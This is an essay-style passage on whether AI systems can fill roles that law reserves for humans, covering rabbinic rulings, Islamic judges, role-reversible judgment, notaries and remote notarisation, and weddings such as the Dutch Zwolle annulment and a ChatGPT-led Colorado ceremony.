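In 1838 Isaac Singer, a Jew from Alsace, invented a machine for rolling matzah dough. Its use spread east, and in 1859 Solomon Kluger, a rabbi in Brody, attacked the machine in print. Joseph Saul Nathanson, the rabbi of nearby Lemberg (now Lviv), answered him the same year.

Some of the arguments were about competence. Opponents feared that scraps of dough would stick in the machinery and ferment. Supporters replied that the machines were quick and that workers could clean them, and better design has since strengthened their case. Kluger also worried about poor people who baked matzah to pay for their own Passover. Nathanson's side replied that nobody had banned printing to protect scribes.

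A machine has no intention, which puts it in the same class as the minor, and improving the machinery would not remove this objection. Nathanson's supporters could say that the operator has the intention and the machine is his instrument. This argument works well for a hand-cranked roller, where every turn comes from a person, but less well for an electric one that runs for hours after someone presses a button. The Talmud's discussion of slaughter with a knife fixed to a wheel provides a precedent. The slaughter is valid if a person turns the wheel. If water turns it, one answer allows only the first stroke after a person releases the water, since later strokes no longer come from his force.

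People who accept electric matzah machines treat the whole run as the result of the operator's act, and have him declare at the start that it is for the sake of the commandment. Others attribute to him only what directly follows the button press. The dispute continues. Many Orthodox Jews eat machine-made matzah on the first night of Passover, many Hasidim refuse it all week, and others eat handmade matzah on the first night and machine-made afterwards. The two sides mostly agree that the machine has no standing of its own, and disagree about how much of what it does counts as a person's act.

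### Can an AI rule on Jewish law?

Recent rabbinic writing focuses on whether an AI can act as a *posek*, a rabbi who rules on questions of Jewish law. Jewish Vues' *IS AN AI POSEK KOSHER?* extends the shared-obligation rule to this role. Looking up an existing ruling is a reference task, which an AI may do better than a person. A new ruling creates a religious status, for example by making a particular chicken kosher for the person who asked. Issuing one is itself a commandment, so only people bound by the commandments can do it. A learned woman or even a child could qualify, but a gentile could not, and an AI even less so. The article concedes that no known text bars a gentile from ruling, which weakens its argument.

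Rabbi Michael Abraham rejects the conclusion. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, written soon after ChatGPT's release, he argues that today's rabbis have no formal authority. People follow them for their expertise, so a machine with enough expertise could rule too, and rabbis could test it with ordination exams. He makes a possible exception for a body with binding authority, such as the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court. Since then, a project called HalachaBench has put AI through a rabbinical exam. The argument against relying on AI for rulings, as given in NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026), is that a ruling requires dialogue with the community and attention to personal circumstances.

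Abraham mainly criticizes a remark, which Rabbi Yaakov Ariel attributes to Rabbi Menashe Klein, that it is better to have a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that did not. Abraham calls this absurd. He seems right about proofreading, since a missed error leaves the scroll defective whether a person or a computer missed it.

Klein's preference has more support for deciding the law. In a Talmudic story, the rabbis are arguing about the purity of an oven when a voice from heaven declares that Rabbi Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority prevails over a source that could not be wrong. A questioner put this principle to Abraham in *Halakhic Ruling by AI*. The story is good evidence that being correct does not give a machine a vote in a rabbinical court. It does not show that individuals are forbidden to consult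 a reliable machine at home, which is most of what Abraham defends.

Other rabbis stress who gives the ruling. Amar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* that Rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as an authority. For Harel, a ruling also depends on the rabbi's personal and spiritual qualities. *AI Paskening Halacha* is stricter, holding that only a soul in a body can communicate the Torah's rulings.

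The most formal statement comes from the Conservative movement, whose law committee voted 18 to 0 in June 2019 for Rabbi Daniel Nevins's opinion, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. Nevins (2019) asked whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf and whether a robot could perform a commandment. He concluded that machines may help with momentous decisions but a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. He compared punishing a machine to punishing a courtyard for "stealing" a goat, in a passage reprinted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025).

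The courtyard comes from a Talmudic discussion of wrongdoing. Normally a person who sends an agent to commit a sin is not liable as if he had done it himself, because the agent should have refused. But if a stolen animal wanders into a man's courtyard and he shuts the gate, he is the thief. Ravina attributed this to the courtyard having no duties, and Rav Sama to its having no choice. These explanations can lead to different results for current AI agents. Nevins wrote in 2019 that machines could not refuse orders within their operating parameters, but today's models refuse some requests. Under Ravina's test, the user still answers for what the AI does. Under Rav Sama's, the user's liability might be weaker if the machine really could have refused, though nobody else would answer for the act.

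### Judges and muftis in Islamic law

Classical Islamic law sets comparable conditions for a *qadi*, a judge whose decisions bind the parties. Al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century jurist in Baghdad, required a qadi to be a free adult Muslim man of sound mind, with good sight and hearing, an upright character and knowledge of the law. Jurists disagreed about some of these conditions. Abu Hanifa, the founder of a Sunni school of law, let women judge in matters on which they could testify, and let non-Muslims judge members of their own religion. Letting non-Muslims do this fits the idea that a judge should live under the law he applies.

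A mufti issues a fatwa, a legal opinion that does not bind the person who asks for it. The conditions for being a mufti are looser, so a woman or a slave can qualify, but a mufti must still be an upright Muslim. Institutions have accepted software as an aid. Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched an automated service for common questions in 2019. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state fatwa office, held an international conference on AI in August 2025. It holds that AI can help a mufti but cannot replace one, partly because a mufti has to understand the questioner's circumstances.

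### Role-reversibility

Two American law professors, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, make a similar argument on secular grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should be open to having such decisions made about them.

1. Machines may come to judge more accurately than people, so a defence of human judges that relies on machine error will not last.
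2. In a democracy the way people reach a decision matters as well as the result, because citizens are supposed to govern themselves as equals.
3. A judgment is an act of self-government only if the judge and the judged could, in some meaningful sense, change places.
4. A machine cannot change places with a defendant, because no court will try it or send it to prison.
5. A machine's judgment of a human being therefore lacks something a democracy requires, even if it is correct.

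The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The criminal jury supports that premise best, since jurors come from the general population and any of them could be a defendant next year. A juror can look at the accused and think "there but for the grace of God". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson claim that this explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not claim it is why juries arose.

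They require a judge to face the same kind of danger as the defendant, whereas the Mishnah requires a shofar blower to have the same duty as the listeners. If the blower lacks that duty, the listeners have not fulfilled theirs. The argument against AI judges is a reason not to appoint one, but if a legislature did, its judgments could still be valid in law.

Human judges do not always meet the requirement. A wealthy judge born in the United States will never face eviction, and the government cannot lawfully deport him. If changing places must be a real possibility, he should not hear eviction or deportation cases. If it is enough that he might have been born poor or abroad, he qualifies, but the requirement is then rather weak. Anatole France made the same point about shared duties when he joked that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

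The best reply is that reversibility comes in degrees. The judge is subject to the criminal law, can lose a lawsuit, and, having lived a human life much like the immigrant's, can imagine being deported. On this reading, the argument counts against a bench drawn entirely from the rich and native-born as well as an AI bench. It also no longer separates humans sharply from machines, because an AI would be at the bottom of a scale on which some human judges already rank low.

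Corporations are harder to classify. An insurer that refuses to pay for an operation will never need one itself. Its claims manager might, though company policy may leave the manager little to decide. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could restrict their argument to public power, but then it would not count against an insurer's AI, which may affect more lives than a criminal court does. They could instead count the insurer as reversible because courts can fine or dissolve it, but then an AI with assets to lose might also count.

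An AI that judges only other AIs seems to meet the requirement that judge and judged could change places. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Suppose an AI arbitrator settles disputes between trading agents and can ban them from a market, and another arbitrator can ban it in turn. Their positions are reversible, at least formally. But if a banned agent belongs to a small shop, the shopkeeper loses income, and the arbitrator cannot change places with the shopkeeper. An AI judge therefore meets the requirement only when no human bears the result. The fact that an AI can be deleted would not qualify it to sentence people either, unless deletion affects an AI somewhat as prison affects a person.

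Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges need reversibility but denies that AI judges necessarily do. On this view, reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the purpose is to stop a ruling class from writing harsh rules for everyone else, an AI with no class interests might not need the safeguard. This is a strong objection to any version of the argument that treats reversibility as a means. It is weaker if being judged by an equal is valuable in itself, but then a defendant can fairly ask how many extra wrongful convictions that value justifies.

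A legislature could also adopt AI judges by democratic vote. The legislators and their voters would all be subject to the new courts, so the people would be governing themselves in making that choice. Defenders of reversibility can answer that statutes leave many questions open, and that whoever settles those questions in a particular case also governs.

In a second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. They draw on the Roman philosopher Seneca, among others. Seneca fits their argument awkwardly, because he addressed his essay on mercy to the emperor Nero, whom no court could try. He asked Nero less to imagine himself on trial than to remember that everyone has done wrong. If that is the basis of mercy, a judge needs to share human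 failings more than to be exposed to punishment. An AI that makes mistakes has failings of a sort, but whether it could recognise itself in a defendant is a different question from whether anyone could put it on trial.

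## Attestation: what a notary's presence adds

A notary supplies attestation, a formal statement by an authorised witness that something happened or is genuine. The notary does not judge anyone or need to share a duty with the people who come to the desk, so of the five reasons for requiring a person, the need for a witness ought to explain this office best.

In the United States, a notary public is often a bank clerk or paralegal who holds a state commission. State rules vary, but many follow a model statute, the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018). The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2026) lists 24 states and the District of Columbia that have enacted the model statute's rule on when a notary may refuse to act.

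### A deed, step by step

Suppose a woman has signed a deed selling her house. The county will record it only if a notary takes her acknowledgment, which is her declaration that she signed the deed for the purpose it states. She can sign at home, but she must appear before the notary to say that the signature is hers.

The notary then identifies her. If they know each other from earlier dealings, she needs no papers. Otherwise she shows a passport, a driving licence or another government-issued ID, or brings a witness who swears to her identity. The notary can ask for more proof if the photograph is a poor match.

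A notary may refuse to act if not satisfied that the signer is competent or is signing knowingly and voluntarily. But the Uniform Law Commission explains that notaries have no duty to determine either point and need no expertise to refuse. Under the model statute, a notary who sees a son gripping his mother's arm can send them both away, but does not have to look for signs of pressure.

Next the notary signs and dates a certificate. The model law's short form begins "This record was acknowledged before me". By signing it, the notary certifies that the required checks took place. The notary also adds a stamp showing his or her name and state.

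Some states also require a journal entry with the time, document type, signer's name and evidence of identity. The model leaves this optional because critics call it burdensome. The Utah Legislature's *Notary Amendments* (2026) requires most notaries commissioned on or after 6 May 2026 to keep a journal and to record each refusal and the reason for it.

The notary does not certify that the deed is lawful, that the price is fair or that the woman owns the house.

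### Only an individual

The model statute defines a notary public as an individual whom the state has commissioned. It uses "individual" only for human beings, whereas "person" also covers companies and governments. Utah law and a federal bill on remote notarisation, the U.S. Senate's *Securing and Enabling Commerce Using Remote and Electronic Notarization Act of 2025* (2025), also use "individual". An AI system would therefore not qualify even if a legislature made it a legal person, just as a bank does not qualify even if it employs notaries.

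A notary's commission requires little competence. Applicants must be at least eighteen, be citizens or permanent residents, live or work in the state, and read and write English. An examination is optional.

Most of the scheme's other rules make the notary answerable. The applicant swears an oath of office. The state can suspend or revoke the commission for dishonesty, incompetence or neglect of duty, after notice and a hearing. Victims can still sue and prosecutors can bring charges, and the notary has none of the immunities that state officials have. In Bovens's terms, the commissioning office is a forum that can impose consequences on the notary.

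States can also require a surety bond, a guarantee from which victims can recover money. The Uniform Law Commission concedes that a bond large enough to cover many transactions might be prohibitively expensive, but hopes that even a modest one will impress on notaries that their function matters. Louisiana raised its bond from $10,000 to $50,000 in February 2026, according to a notary supplier's *Legislative Report*, though the new amount is still far less than most houses cost.

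As with Catholic sacraments, the validity of a notarial act depends mainly on whether the person performing it holds the office. A notary who never looks at the signer's passport breaks the rules and may lose the commission, but the notarial act stands, though a court can still set aside a forged deed. Conflicts of interest are an exception, and a court can annul the act if the notary or the notary's spouse is a party to the document or benefits directly from it. Someone without a commission cannot perform a notarial act, however carefully they check everything, although the law offers cures for some defective acts.

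### The German notary

In Germany and other civil-law countries, a notary holds a different kind of office. A German notary is a fully trained lawyer who holds an independent public office under the Federal Notaries Act. Under the German Civil Code, a contract to sell land is void unless a notary records it, although a later transfer entered in the land register makes the contract valid.

The Notarial Recording Act requires the notary to find out what the parties want, clarify the facts, explain the legal consequences and take care that inexperienced parties are not disadvantaged. The notary must refuse if the parties are plainly pursuing an unlawful or dishonest purpose. The parties must then hear the whole document read aloud in the notary's presence, approve it and sign it. The Act does not say who has to read, so a clerk may do it, but the notary, as the office-holder, must be present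 and listen.

Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a notarial deed is full proof that the parties declared what it records, though an opponent may prove that the record is wrong. A creditor can also enforce certain claims without suing first if the debtor agrees to this in the deed.

The model statute bars American notaries who are not lawyers from drafting legal documents or giving legal advice. They also may not call themselves "notario publico", because immigrants from civil-law countries might expect the legal help that notaries give there.

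Germany once reserved the office of notary for its own citizens, but in 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could not. The court held that notaries do not exercise official authority in the sense of the EU treaties, partly because they authenticate agreements the parties have freely made. On that view, the sale is the act of the buyer and seller, though it needs the notary's act to be valid. The ruling also makes it hard to explain the office by the notary's standing, at least as far as citizenship is concerned.

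A machine could take over much of the German notary's work, such as drafting a contract, explaining it in plain words and spotting a one-sided clause. But refusing a dishonest deal calls for judgment, and the notary is personally liable for breaches of official duty. The case for requiring a human is therefore stronger than it is for a notary in an American bank, though much of it still concerns how well someone does the work.

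### Notarising by video

The American model law at first ruled out appearance by live video. Its drafters thought that video gave notaries too little opportunity to identify signers and judge whether they were competent and willing. In 2018 they added a section that allows video in place of physical presence, on the ground that technology could now serve those purposes.

Software now does much of the identification. Unless the notary knows the signer or a credible witness vouches for her, a third party must verify her identity in at least two different ways. It can ask her questions about her history drawn from databases, analyse the security features of her identity card, or compare biometric data such as her face or voice. The Uniform Law Commission rates the certainty of such identity checks as "comparable to or better than" that of a face-to-face meeting. The notary confirms that the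 signer has the same document, watches and listens, and makes a recording that must normally be kept for at least ten years.

Nearly every state allows remote notarisation in some form (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Cramer Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Authorize Remote Online Notarizations Nationwide*, 2025). Software is also taking over more of the live session. *Secured Signing adds continuous identity checks to remote notarization* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that repeatedly matches the signer's face and checks for deepfakes during the signing. These checks are meant to stop a fraudster from taking a verified person's place halfway through.

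Some rules still rely on the notary's own senses. According to the National Notary Association (2025), a notary in North Carolina generally may not proceed if, in the notary's judgment, the signer's voice seems altered, filtered or simulated. That is a hard judgment for an ordinary listener. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) describes how deepfakes have led Hany Farid, a leading expert in detecting faked media, to doubt his own skill. If he has trouble, a notary at a laptop will probably catch only the clumsy fakes.

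### If the machine never misses a fake

If software could detect every forged passport and synthetic face, identification would no longer be a reason to require a human notary. Checking for pressure is harder to automate, because a good notary who suspects that a son is pressuring his mother to sign can ask him to leave the room and chat with her for a while. But an AI system on a video call could also ask him to leave. If people do this better, it is because they are more skilled, and evidence could later show that AI systems have caught up.

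A witness must also be able to say later what happened. A recording is usually a better record than a notary's memory of one signature among thousands, but nobody can question a recording about what happened off camera. Because people can now fake video convincingly, a court also has to ask who made the recording and who has had custody of it since. Somebody has to vouch for the recording and face punishment if it is false, so the need for a witness becomes largely a need for someone answerable.

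Answerability matters here because checks sometimes fail. The bond compensates victims, and the threat of losing a commission deters carelessness and bribery. Automated systems also err, and criminals attack them, so it makes sense to require somebody to answer for their results. But the company that runs the software could do that, so this reasoning doesn't require a human to look at the passport.

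### AI and proxies at the January 2026 meeting

Notary administrators, the state officials who oversee notaries, discussed AI at the NASS winter conference on 30 January 2026. In their slides, they accept that AI can make preparing documents more efficient, but warn that during and after the notarial act it could put personal data at risk, weaken trust by reducing human contact, and harm the notary's "personal judgment and contextual understanding". They add that existing laws may not deal adequately with AI's role. They suggest guidelines, training and human oversight as remedies, but NASS does not answer the hard question of which decisions a human must make.

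The National Notary Association's *Conference discusses AI, notarization errors and disability laws affecting Notaries in 2025* (2025) reports that in several states, notaries and members of the public had relied on wrong AI answers about notary law. One state rejected training courses written entirely by AI because they misstated its laws. These were failures of competence, and we can learn little from them about the purpose of a notary.

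The same slides list two questions that test the office more directly: whether notaries with disabilities should be allowed to use proxies, and which tasks a proxy may perform at the notary's direction. The administrators had discussed both at their summer 2025 meeting, and the slides leave them open.

Florida and Utah law allows notaries some help with signing and sealing. Under the Florida Statutes' *Prohibited acts* (2024), a notary whose disability limits handwriting may sign certificates with a signature stamp after sending the state a sample. An opinion of the Florida Attorney General states the general rule that an authorised helper may write a person's signature in that person's presence and at that person's direction. In Utah nobody else may use a notary's seal, except that the company that supplies an electronic seal may apply it to complete the notary's own act. In each case the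 notary has decided to notarise, and the stamp, helper or company is a means of carrying out that decision.

At the other extreme, a proxy meets the signer, examines her passport, decides that she is willing and reports to a notary, who signs in another room. The proxy does the notary's work without a commission, and the signer never appears before the notary.

The difficult cases lie in between. For example, a blind notary might question the signer herself but rely on an assistant to say whether the signer's face matches the photograph. The North Carolina Secretary of State's *Notary Public Division* (2025) defines a "form preparer" as someone who enters information at another's direction without independent judgment or discretion. That definition concerns the state's own paperwork, but it describes a pure instrument well. The assistant is more than that, because comparing the face with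 the photograph takes some judgment.

The law lets a sighted notary on a video call rely on software to match the signer's face to their ID. A state that allows this would struggle to justify barring a blind notary from using an assistant or an app when the signer is in the same room. A consistent rule would let a person or device see or move for the notary, but would require the notary to deal with the signer directly, decide whether to certify, and be free to refuse. Under that rule, an AI agent could do nearly everything except give the certificate.

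The model statute forbids a notary to let "another individual" use the stamping device to perform a notarial act. Because "individual" means a human being, the ban does not obviously cover an AI agent. But if an agent stamped a deed on its own initiative, the deed would still not be notarised, because the agent has no commission.

### Doing without the notary

Lawmakers do not have to choose between a human notary and a machine one. They can drop the office.

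In 1976, the US Congress made the notary unnecessary for many federal purposes. Under section 1746 of title 28 of the United States Code, where federal law calls for a sworn written statement, a person can usually sign and date an unsworn one instead, declaring "under penalty of perjury" that it is true. The statement has the same force as an affidavit sworn before a notary. The exceptions are depositions, oaths of office and oaths that must be taken before a specified official other than a notary. Congress evidently thought that federal courts and agencies could do without notaries more easily than without other officials.

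The European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014 lets businesses do some of the work of attestation. It covers "trust services", such as issuing certificates for electronic signatures and time-stamping files, and allows the provider to be a natural or a legal person. A "qualified" provider must verify a customer's identity before issuing a certificate for a signature. A signature made with a qualified certificate and an approved device has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Courts must presume that a qualified time stamp's date and time are accurate and that nobody has altered the data since, even though no person watched the file arrive.

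A company is accountable for these services. An outside body audits it at least every two years, and a public supervisor can withdraw its qualified status. If a qualified provider breaks the regulation and a customer is harmed as a result, the law presumes the provider was at fault unless the provider proves otherwise. This is a heavier burden than most American notaries bear, and it doesn't require the software itself to be legally accountable.

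The regulation does not change national rules about the form of contracts, so a German house sale still needs a notary. A qualified signature shows who signed, but the notary also explains the contract to the buyer.

### Habit, interest or deterrence

NASS (2005), in a resolution it renewed in August 2025, calls notaries "the time-tested defense against identity fraud". In the same resolution, NASS claims that only its members and other state commissioning authorities have the right to set standards for new forms of notarisation, so they have an interest in the office. A sceptic could say that American notaries survive from habit, or because people earn a living from them.

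The sceptic can also point to what happens in practice. State officials told the 2025 conference that notaries had forgotten their seals and failed to require signers to appear. In the American mortgage scandal of 2010, notaries stamped affidavits that bank employees had signed in bulk without reading. Section 1746 has also let federal courts manage with far fewer notaries for half a century.

Defenders can reply that a disinterested witness makes fraud harder. A forger must fool the notary, bribe the notary or steal the stamp, and each adds a risk of getting caught. Investigators can find and question the notary, and the journal may show whether the notarization took place. However, this disinterest is limited, because the model statute allows notaries to act for their employers as long as they do not benefit directly from the transaction.

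The evidence on whether notaries deter fraud is hard to interpret. NASS reports growing concern about deed fraud, in which someone records a deed in the name of an owner who knows nothing about it. Deeds normally need an acknowledgment, so notaries do not stop all of this fraud, but these cases don't show how much more there would be without them. A study committee of the Uniform Law Commission settled on seven possible remedies, only two of which involve notaries: an electronic notification system and dual authentication for notarial acts. The others include letting owners freeze their titles and letting recorders flag suspicious filings.

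The sceptic is most convincing about sworn statements, where a notary adds little beyond proof of who signed. The person who signs a false declaration is the one who risks prosecution for perjury, and the other side in a lawsuit can often question that person.

The victim of a forged deed is an owner who is not in the room when it is signed. A perjury warning printed on the deed will not deter a thief who signs in the owner's name and then disappears. The owner needs someone with a reason to check the signer's identity properly. A notary, who has a commission to lose, has such a reason. A company would too if the law presumed it at fault, as eIDAS does, whenever its identity check let a thief through.

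## Defective authority: when a wedding had the wrong officiant or the wrong words

Someone without a commission cannot notarise a deed, though the law can cure some defects in notarial acts. It goes further in curing defective weddings, because a couple may have bought a house and had children before anyone notices a mistake. Most of these cures deal with an officiant who lacked authority, but a marriage in the Dutch city of Zwolle was invalid even though the officiant had authority.

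### The wedding in Zwolle

The couple held their wedding on 19 April 2025, the tenth anniversary of their relationship. They wanted a light-hearted ceremony and asked a close friend to conduct it. Dutch municipalities can appoint people from outside their staff as "extraordinary" registrars, and the friend held this office for the day. The *Wet van 14 oktober 1993* (Staatsblad, 1993) requires an extraordinary registrar to swear or promise before a court to follow the law on civil status with the utmost care.

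Article 1:67 of the Dutch Civil Code requires the couple to state, before the registrar and the witnesses, that they accept each other as spouses and will faithfully fulfil all the duties that the law attaches to marriage. The registrar must then declare them married and draw up the certificate.

Nobody at the Zwolle wedding mentioned the legal duties of marriage. The friend asked the groom whether he promised to stand by the bride and to laugh, grow and love together with her. He asked the bride whether she chose to keep supporting and teasing the groom even when life was bad. Both said yes, and the friend pronounced them husband and wife and above all "a team, a crazy couple", as translated in The Independent's *ChatGPT marriage vows ruled invalid in the Netherlands, court rules*.

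A municipal registrar was there to supervise. In NL Times' *Couple denies using ChatGPT for wedding ceremony after court annuls marriage* (2026), the couple say that a guest asked the registrar whether they should repeat the "I do" when they cut the cake, and that the registrar thought the ceremony was fine. The municipality confirms that its registrar saw no need to intervene. A civil registry official discovered the mistake when listening to an audio recording. The couple heard about it three months after the wedding, when they were back from their honeymoon. The municipality had to inform the public prosecutor, who asked the District Court of Overijssel to have the marriage certificate struck from the register.

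The court ruled on 5 January 2026. According to the law firm Buren's Japanese translation of the judgment (2026), the couple admitted that the declaration was missing but denied that this was their fault. They said they had believed they were married and that either registrar could have corrected the mistake on the spot. Aaj News' *Dutch couple’s marriage annulled due to ChatGPT speech* (2026) reports that they also argued they had intended to marry whatever the wording was. They asked the court to let them at least keep their wedding date.

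The court asked whether the couple's answers had the same meaning as the declaration in the Code, even if the words differed, and found too little to show that they did. The Catholic Church treats altered sacramental formulas in much the same way, although its ruling on "We baptize" shows that even a small change of meaning can invalidate a sacrament. The couple meant to marry, but their intention could not replace the missing declaration. Their case is the reverse of Austin's insincere promise, in which a man who says the right words without meaning them is still bound.

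The court therefore held that the first ceremony had not created a marriage, and that it could not disregard the law for the sake of the date. By then the couple had married in a second, short ceremony at the town hall in July.

According to the judgment, the friend used ChatGPT to compose the speech. The couple deny this in DutchNews' *Wedding speech was checked by ChatGPT, not written by it* (2026), saying that he wrote the text himself and only asked an AI tool whether it met the legal requirements. If the court is right, the chatbot produced a cheerful speech that lacked a legal formula, which the friend may never have asked for. The chatbot's failure would be worse on the couple's account, because the friend asked whether the speech met the legal requirements and presumably got a wrong answer.

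Whichever version is true, the couple were unmarried because the speech left out the declaration. They would have been married if ChatGPT had written the whole speech and included it. The lawful human officiant and a second official, whose job was to watch the first, were both answerable for their work, but neither prevented the error, which surfaced only because somebody played back a recording.

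### A robot mask in Colorado

Two years earlier, ChatGPT had led a wedding without raising this problem. Reese Wiench and Deyton Truitt married on 24 June 2023 in an old church in Morrison, Colorado. Truitt was about to leave for the army, and they had planned the wedding in five days but had not found an officiant. Longmont Leader's *AI creates Colorado matrimony ceremony* reports that ChatGPT wrote the welcome, the speech and the closing remarks, which the couple had not read beforehand. A recording played through speakers on the stage, where the family had put a robot mask. The couple wrote their own vows.

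ChatGPT had at first declined, objecting that it had no eyes and no body, the bride's father, Stephen Wiench, recalled in Government Technology's *Where did ChatGPT recently officiate a wedding?* The legal obstacle was that it held no office authorised to solemnise marriages, but this did not matter in Colorado. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *C.R.S. Section 14-2-109*, judges, certain officials and religious bodies can solemnise a marriage, but so can "the parties to the marriage". If nobody else solemnises it, one of the spouses completes the certificate and sends it to the county. The couple, Wiench and Truitt, could therefore marry each other without an authorised officiant.

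The father signed the marriage licence because the state does not recognise an AI as an officiant, but it is unclear in what capacity he signed. Larimer County's *Civil Union & Marriage Licenses*, guidance from another Colorado county, states that couples may solemnise their own marriage but a friend or relative may not sign as the officiant. If he signed as a witness, his signature was harmless but unnecessary, because Colorado requires no witnesses. Larimer County invites couples to let their children sign.

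The District of Columbia also lets couples solemnise their own marriages. A 2024 version of the Code of the District of Columbia's *Persons authorized to celebrate marriages* says the purpose of requiring solemnisation is "preserving the evidence of marriages". That purpose calls for a person to act as a witness, and the District lets the spouses fill that role themselves. Its list of authorised celebrants also includes a temporary officiant, whom the mayor or the court clerk authorises for a single wedding. Everyone on the list must be a person aged at least eighteen, so an AI system could not be a temporary officiant.

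An officiant's role therefore depends heavily on where the wedding takes place. If Wiench and Truitt had held the same ceremony in Zwolle, with no registrar, they would not have been legally married. The Zwolle couple's ceremony might well have been valid in Colorado, where section 14-2-109 prescribes no declaration about legal duties.

### Ministers by mail

Many American couples want a friend to officiate at their wedding, and in many states the usual way is to have the friend ordained online. The largest supplier of ordinations is the Universal Life Church, a Californian body with no fixed doctrine except to do what is right. It claims to have ordained more than 20 million ministers, free of charge and without asking what they believe. Yet it thought it important that a person had made the decision to ordain. A law professor who joined while writing *Can Universal Life Church Ministers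 Officiate at Weddings?* for Justia's Verdict received an email insisting that she had been deliberately ordained by "a human being, not by a computer".

American courts have disagreed about whether Universal Life Church ministers can marry people. In the Mississippi case *In re Will of Blackwell* (1988), Cobert Blackwell had married Nadine Fortenberry in November 1984 and died less than three months later. His seven brothers and sisters, who stood to inherit whatever his widow did not, argued that the marriage was invalid because of the officiant, Claude Clark, a constable and a Methodist with Universal Life Church credentials. State law allowed weddings by the "spiritual leader of any other religious body", and the Mississippi Supreme Court held that the church was "enough of a religious body" and Clark "enough of a spiritual leader". One justice agreed with the result but called the reasoning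 "horseshoe jurisprudence", apparently because it treated being close as good enough.

The Virginia Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in *Cramer v. Commonwealth* (1974). Virginia required proof that a minister was ordained and in regular communion with a religious society, and the court said this was not a religious test. It reasoned that the legislature wanted a responsible and reasonably educated person to look after the legal side of a wedding, and trusted churches to choose their ministers with care. A church in which every convert can become a minister at once makes no such choice, so in the court's view it has no "minister."

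This reasoning treats ordination as a proxy for competence and integrity, and it fits badly with religions that reject clergy on principle. A Virginia trial judge, Smith, applied *Cramer* to Sikh temples because any member may conduct their ceremonies. Yet in *In re Ginsburg*, the state's Supreme Court accepted the clerk of a Quaker meeting as a minister, although Quakers do not ordain anyone. Local officials still rely on *Cramer*. Madison County's *Minister Appointment to perform Marriage Ceremonies* cites it as the reason the county's court does not recognise online ordinations.

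New York's courts have disagreed about which officiants can perform a valid marriage. *Can Laypersons Ordained Online as Universal Life Church Ministers, or the Like*, published in Justia's Verdict, traces the dispute to *Ravenal v. Ravenal* (1972), in which the officiant was a folk singer from the couple's encounter group. The trial court found that he was not a "clergyman" because he had no congregation or place of worship. In *Ranieri v. Ranieri* (1989), an appeal court held that a marriage performed by a Universal Life Church minister was void. The husband lost the $90,000 his bride had promised him in a prenuptial agreement, because the agreement depended on a valid marriage. In *Oswald v. Oswald* (2013), a second appeal court rejected this reasoning and held that such marriages may be valid, depending on the facts.

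In 2014, a trial judge heard another dispute, involving a couple who had held a beach wedding in Mexico with a cousin officiating and no licence from anywhere. The judge found the marriage invalid without having to decide whether the cousin was a minister. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Ponorovskaya v. Stecklow*, argues that New York should recognise online ministers. Couples reasonably believe these weddings count, partly because New York City's clerk accepts them. If the purpose is to have a competent adult in charge, there is no particular reason to prefer clergy to anyone else who can follow the rules and fill in the form.

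That argument is hard to answer, and it applies to more than online ministers. If an officiant only has to hear two people consent and then complete a certificate, a capable AI system could do the job. The Virginia court could reply that it wanted a responsible person whom a community had chosen with care, but a legislature that allows self-solemnised marriage has dropped that requirement too.

### Saving the marriage

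The most direct of several ways legislatures can protect couples who relied on the wrong officiant is to let good faith make up for the defect. Section 20-31 of Virginia's code does this for marriages under a Virginia licence. An officiant's lack of authority does not make the marriage void if the officiant professed to have authority, the marriage is otherwise lawful, and at least one spouse fully believed that the couple were lawfully married. Virginia can therefore refuse to authorise online ministers without automatically voiding the marriages they perform.

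A legislature can also validate past marriages in bulk. In *State v. Lynch* (1980), North Carolina's Supreme Court overturned a man's bigamy conviction because his first wedding, conducted by a minister with a mail-order certificate, did not count. The decision cast doubt on the marriages of other couples who had used such ministers. The legislature responded in 1981 by validating existing marriages performed by Universal Life Church ministers, unless a court had already struck them down. The statute did not cover later marriages.

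A legislature can also leave the marriage invalid but protect people from the consequences. Under Colorado's code, someone who lived with a partner in the honest belief that they were married is a "putative spouse" and has the rights of a legal spouse until he or she learns that the marriage is invalid.

The Dutch Civil Code, in an older English translation, combines these approaches. Under article 1:70, a marriage before an unauthorised registrar stands unless a court annuls it. Only the spouses, their parents or the public prosecutor can seek an annulment, and a spouse loses that right if the couple have lived openly as married and hold a certificate from a registrar. Article 1:77 protects children and a spouse who acted in good faith even after an annulment.

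None of this covered the Zwolle couple, because their registrar had authority and their own declaration was missing. There was no marriage to annul, and the certificate should never have been in the register. They would have been better off with an unauthorised registrar who made them say the right words. This follows from the idea that the couple's consent makes the marriage. The state can excuse an official's lack of authority, but it cannot easily supply a declaration the couple never made.

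### De facto officers

Good-faith marriage statutes protect spouses, and the common law's de facto officer doctrine protects people who rely on other decisions by public officials. Under this doctrine, if an official appears to have been lawfully appointed, which lawyers call "colour of title", their acts bind the public even if the appointment later proves defective. A town clerk may have issued hundreds of permits before anyone discovers that the clerk's election was void. The applicants could not have investigated the election, and undoing every permit would hurt them more than the clerk. Augustine similarly argued that a minister's hidden sin could not undo a baptism.

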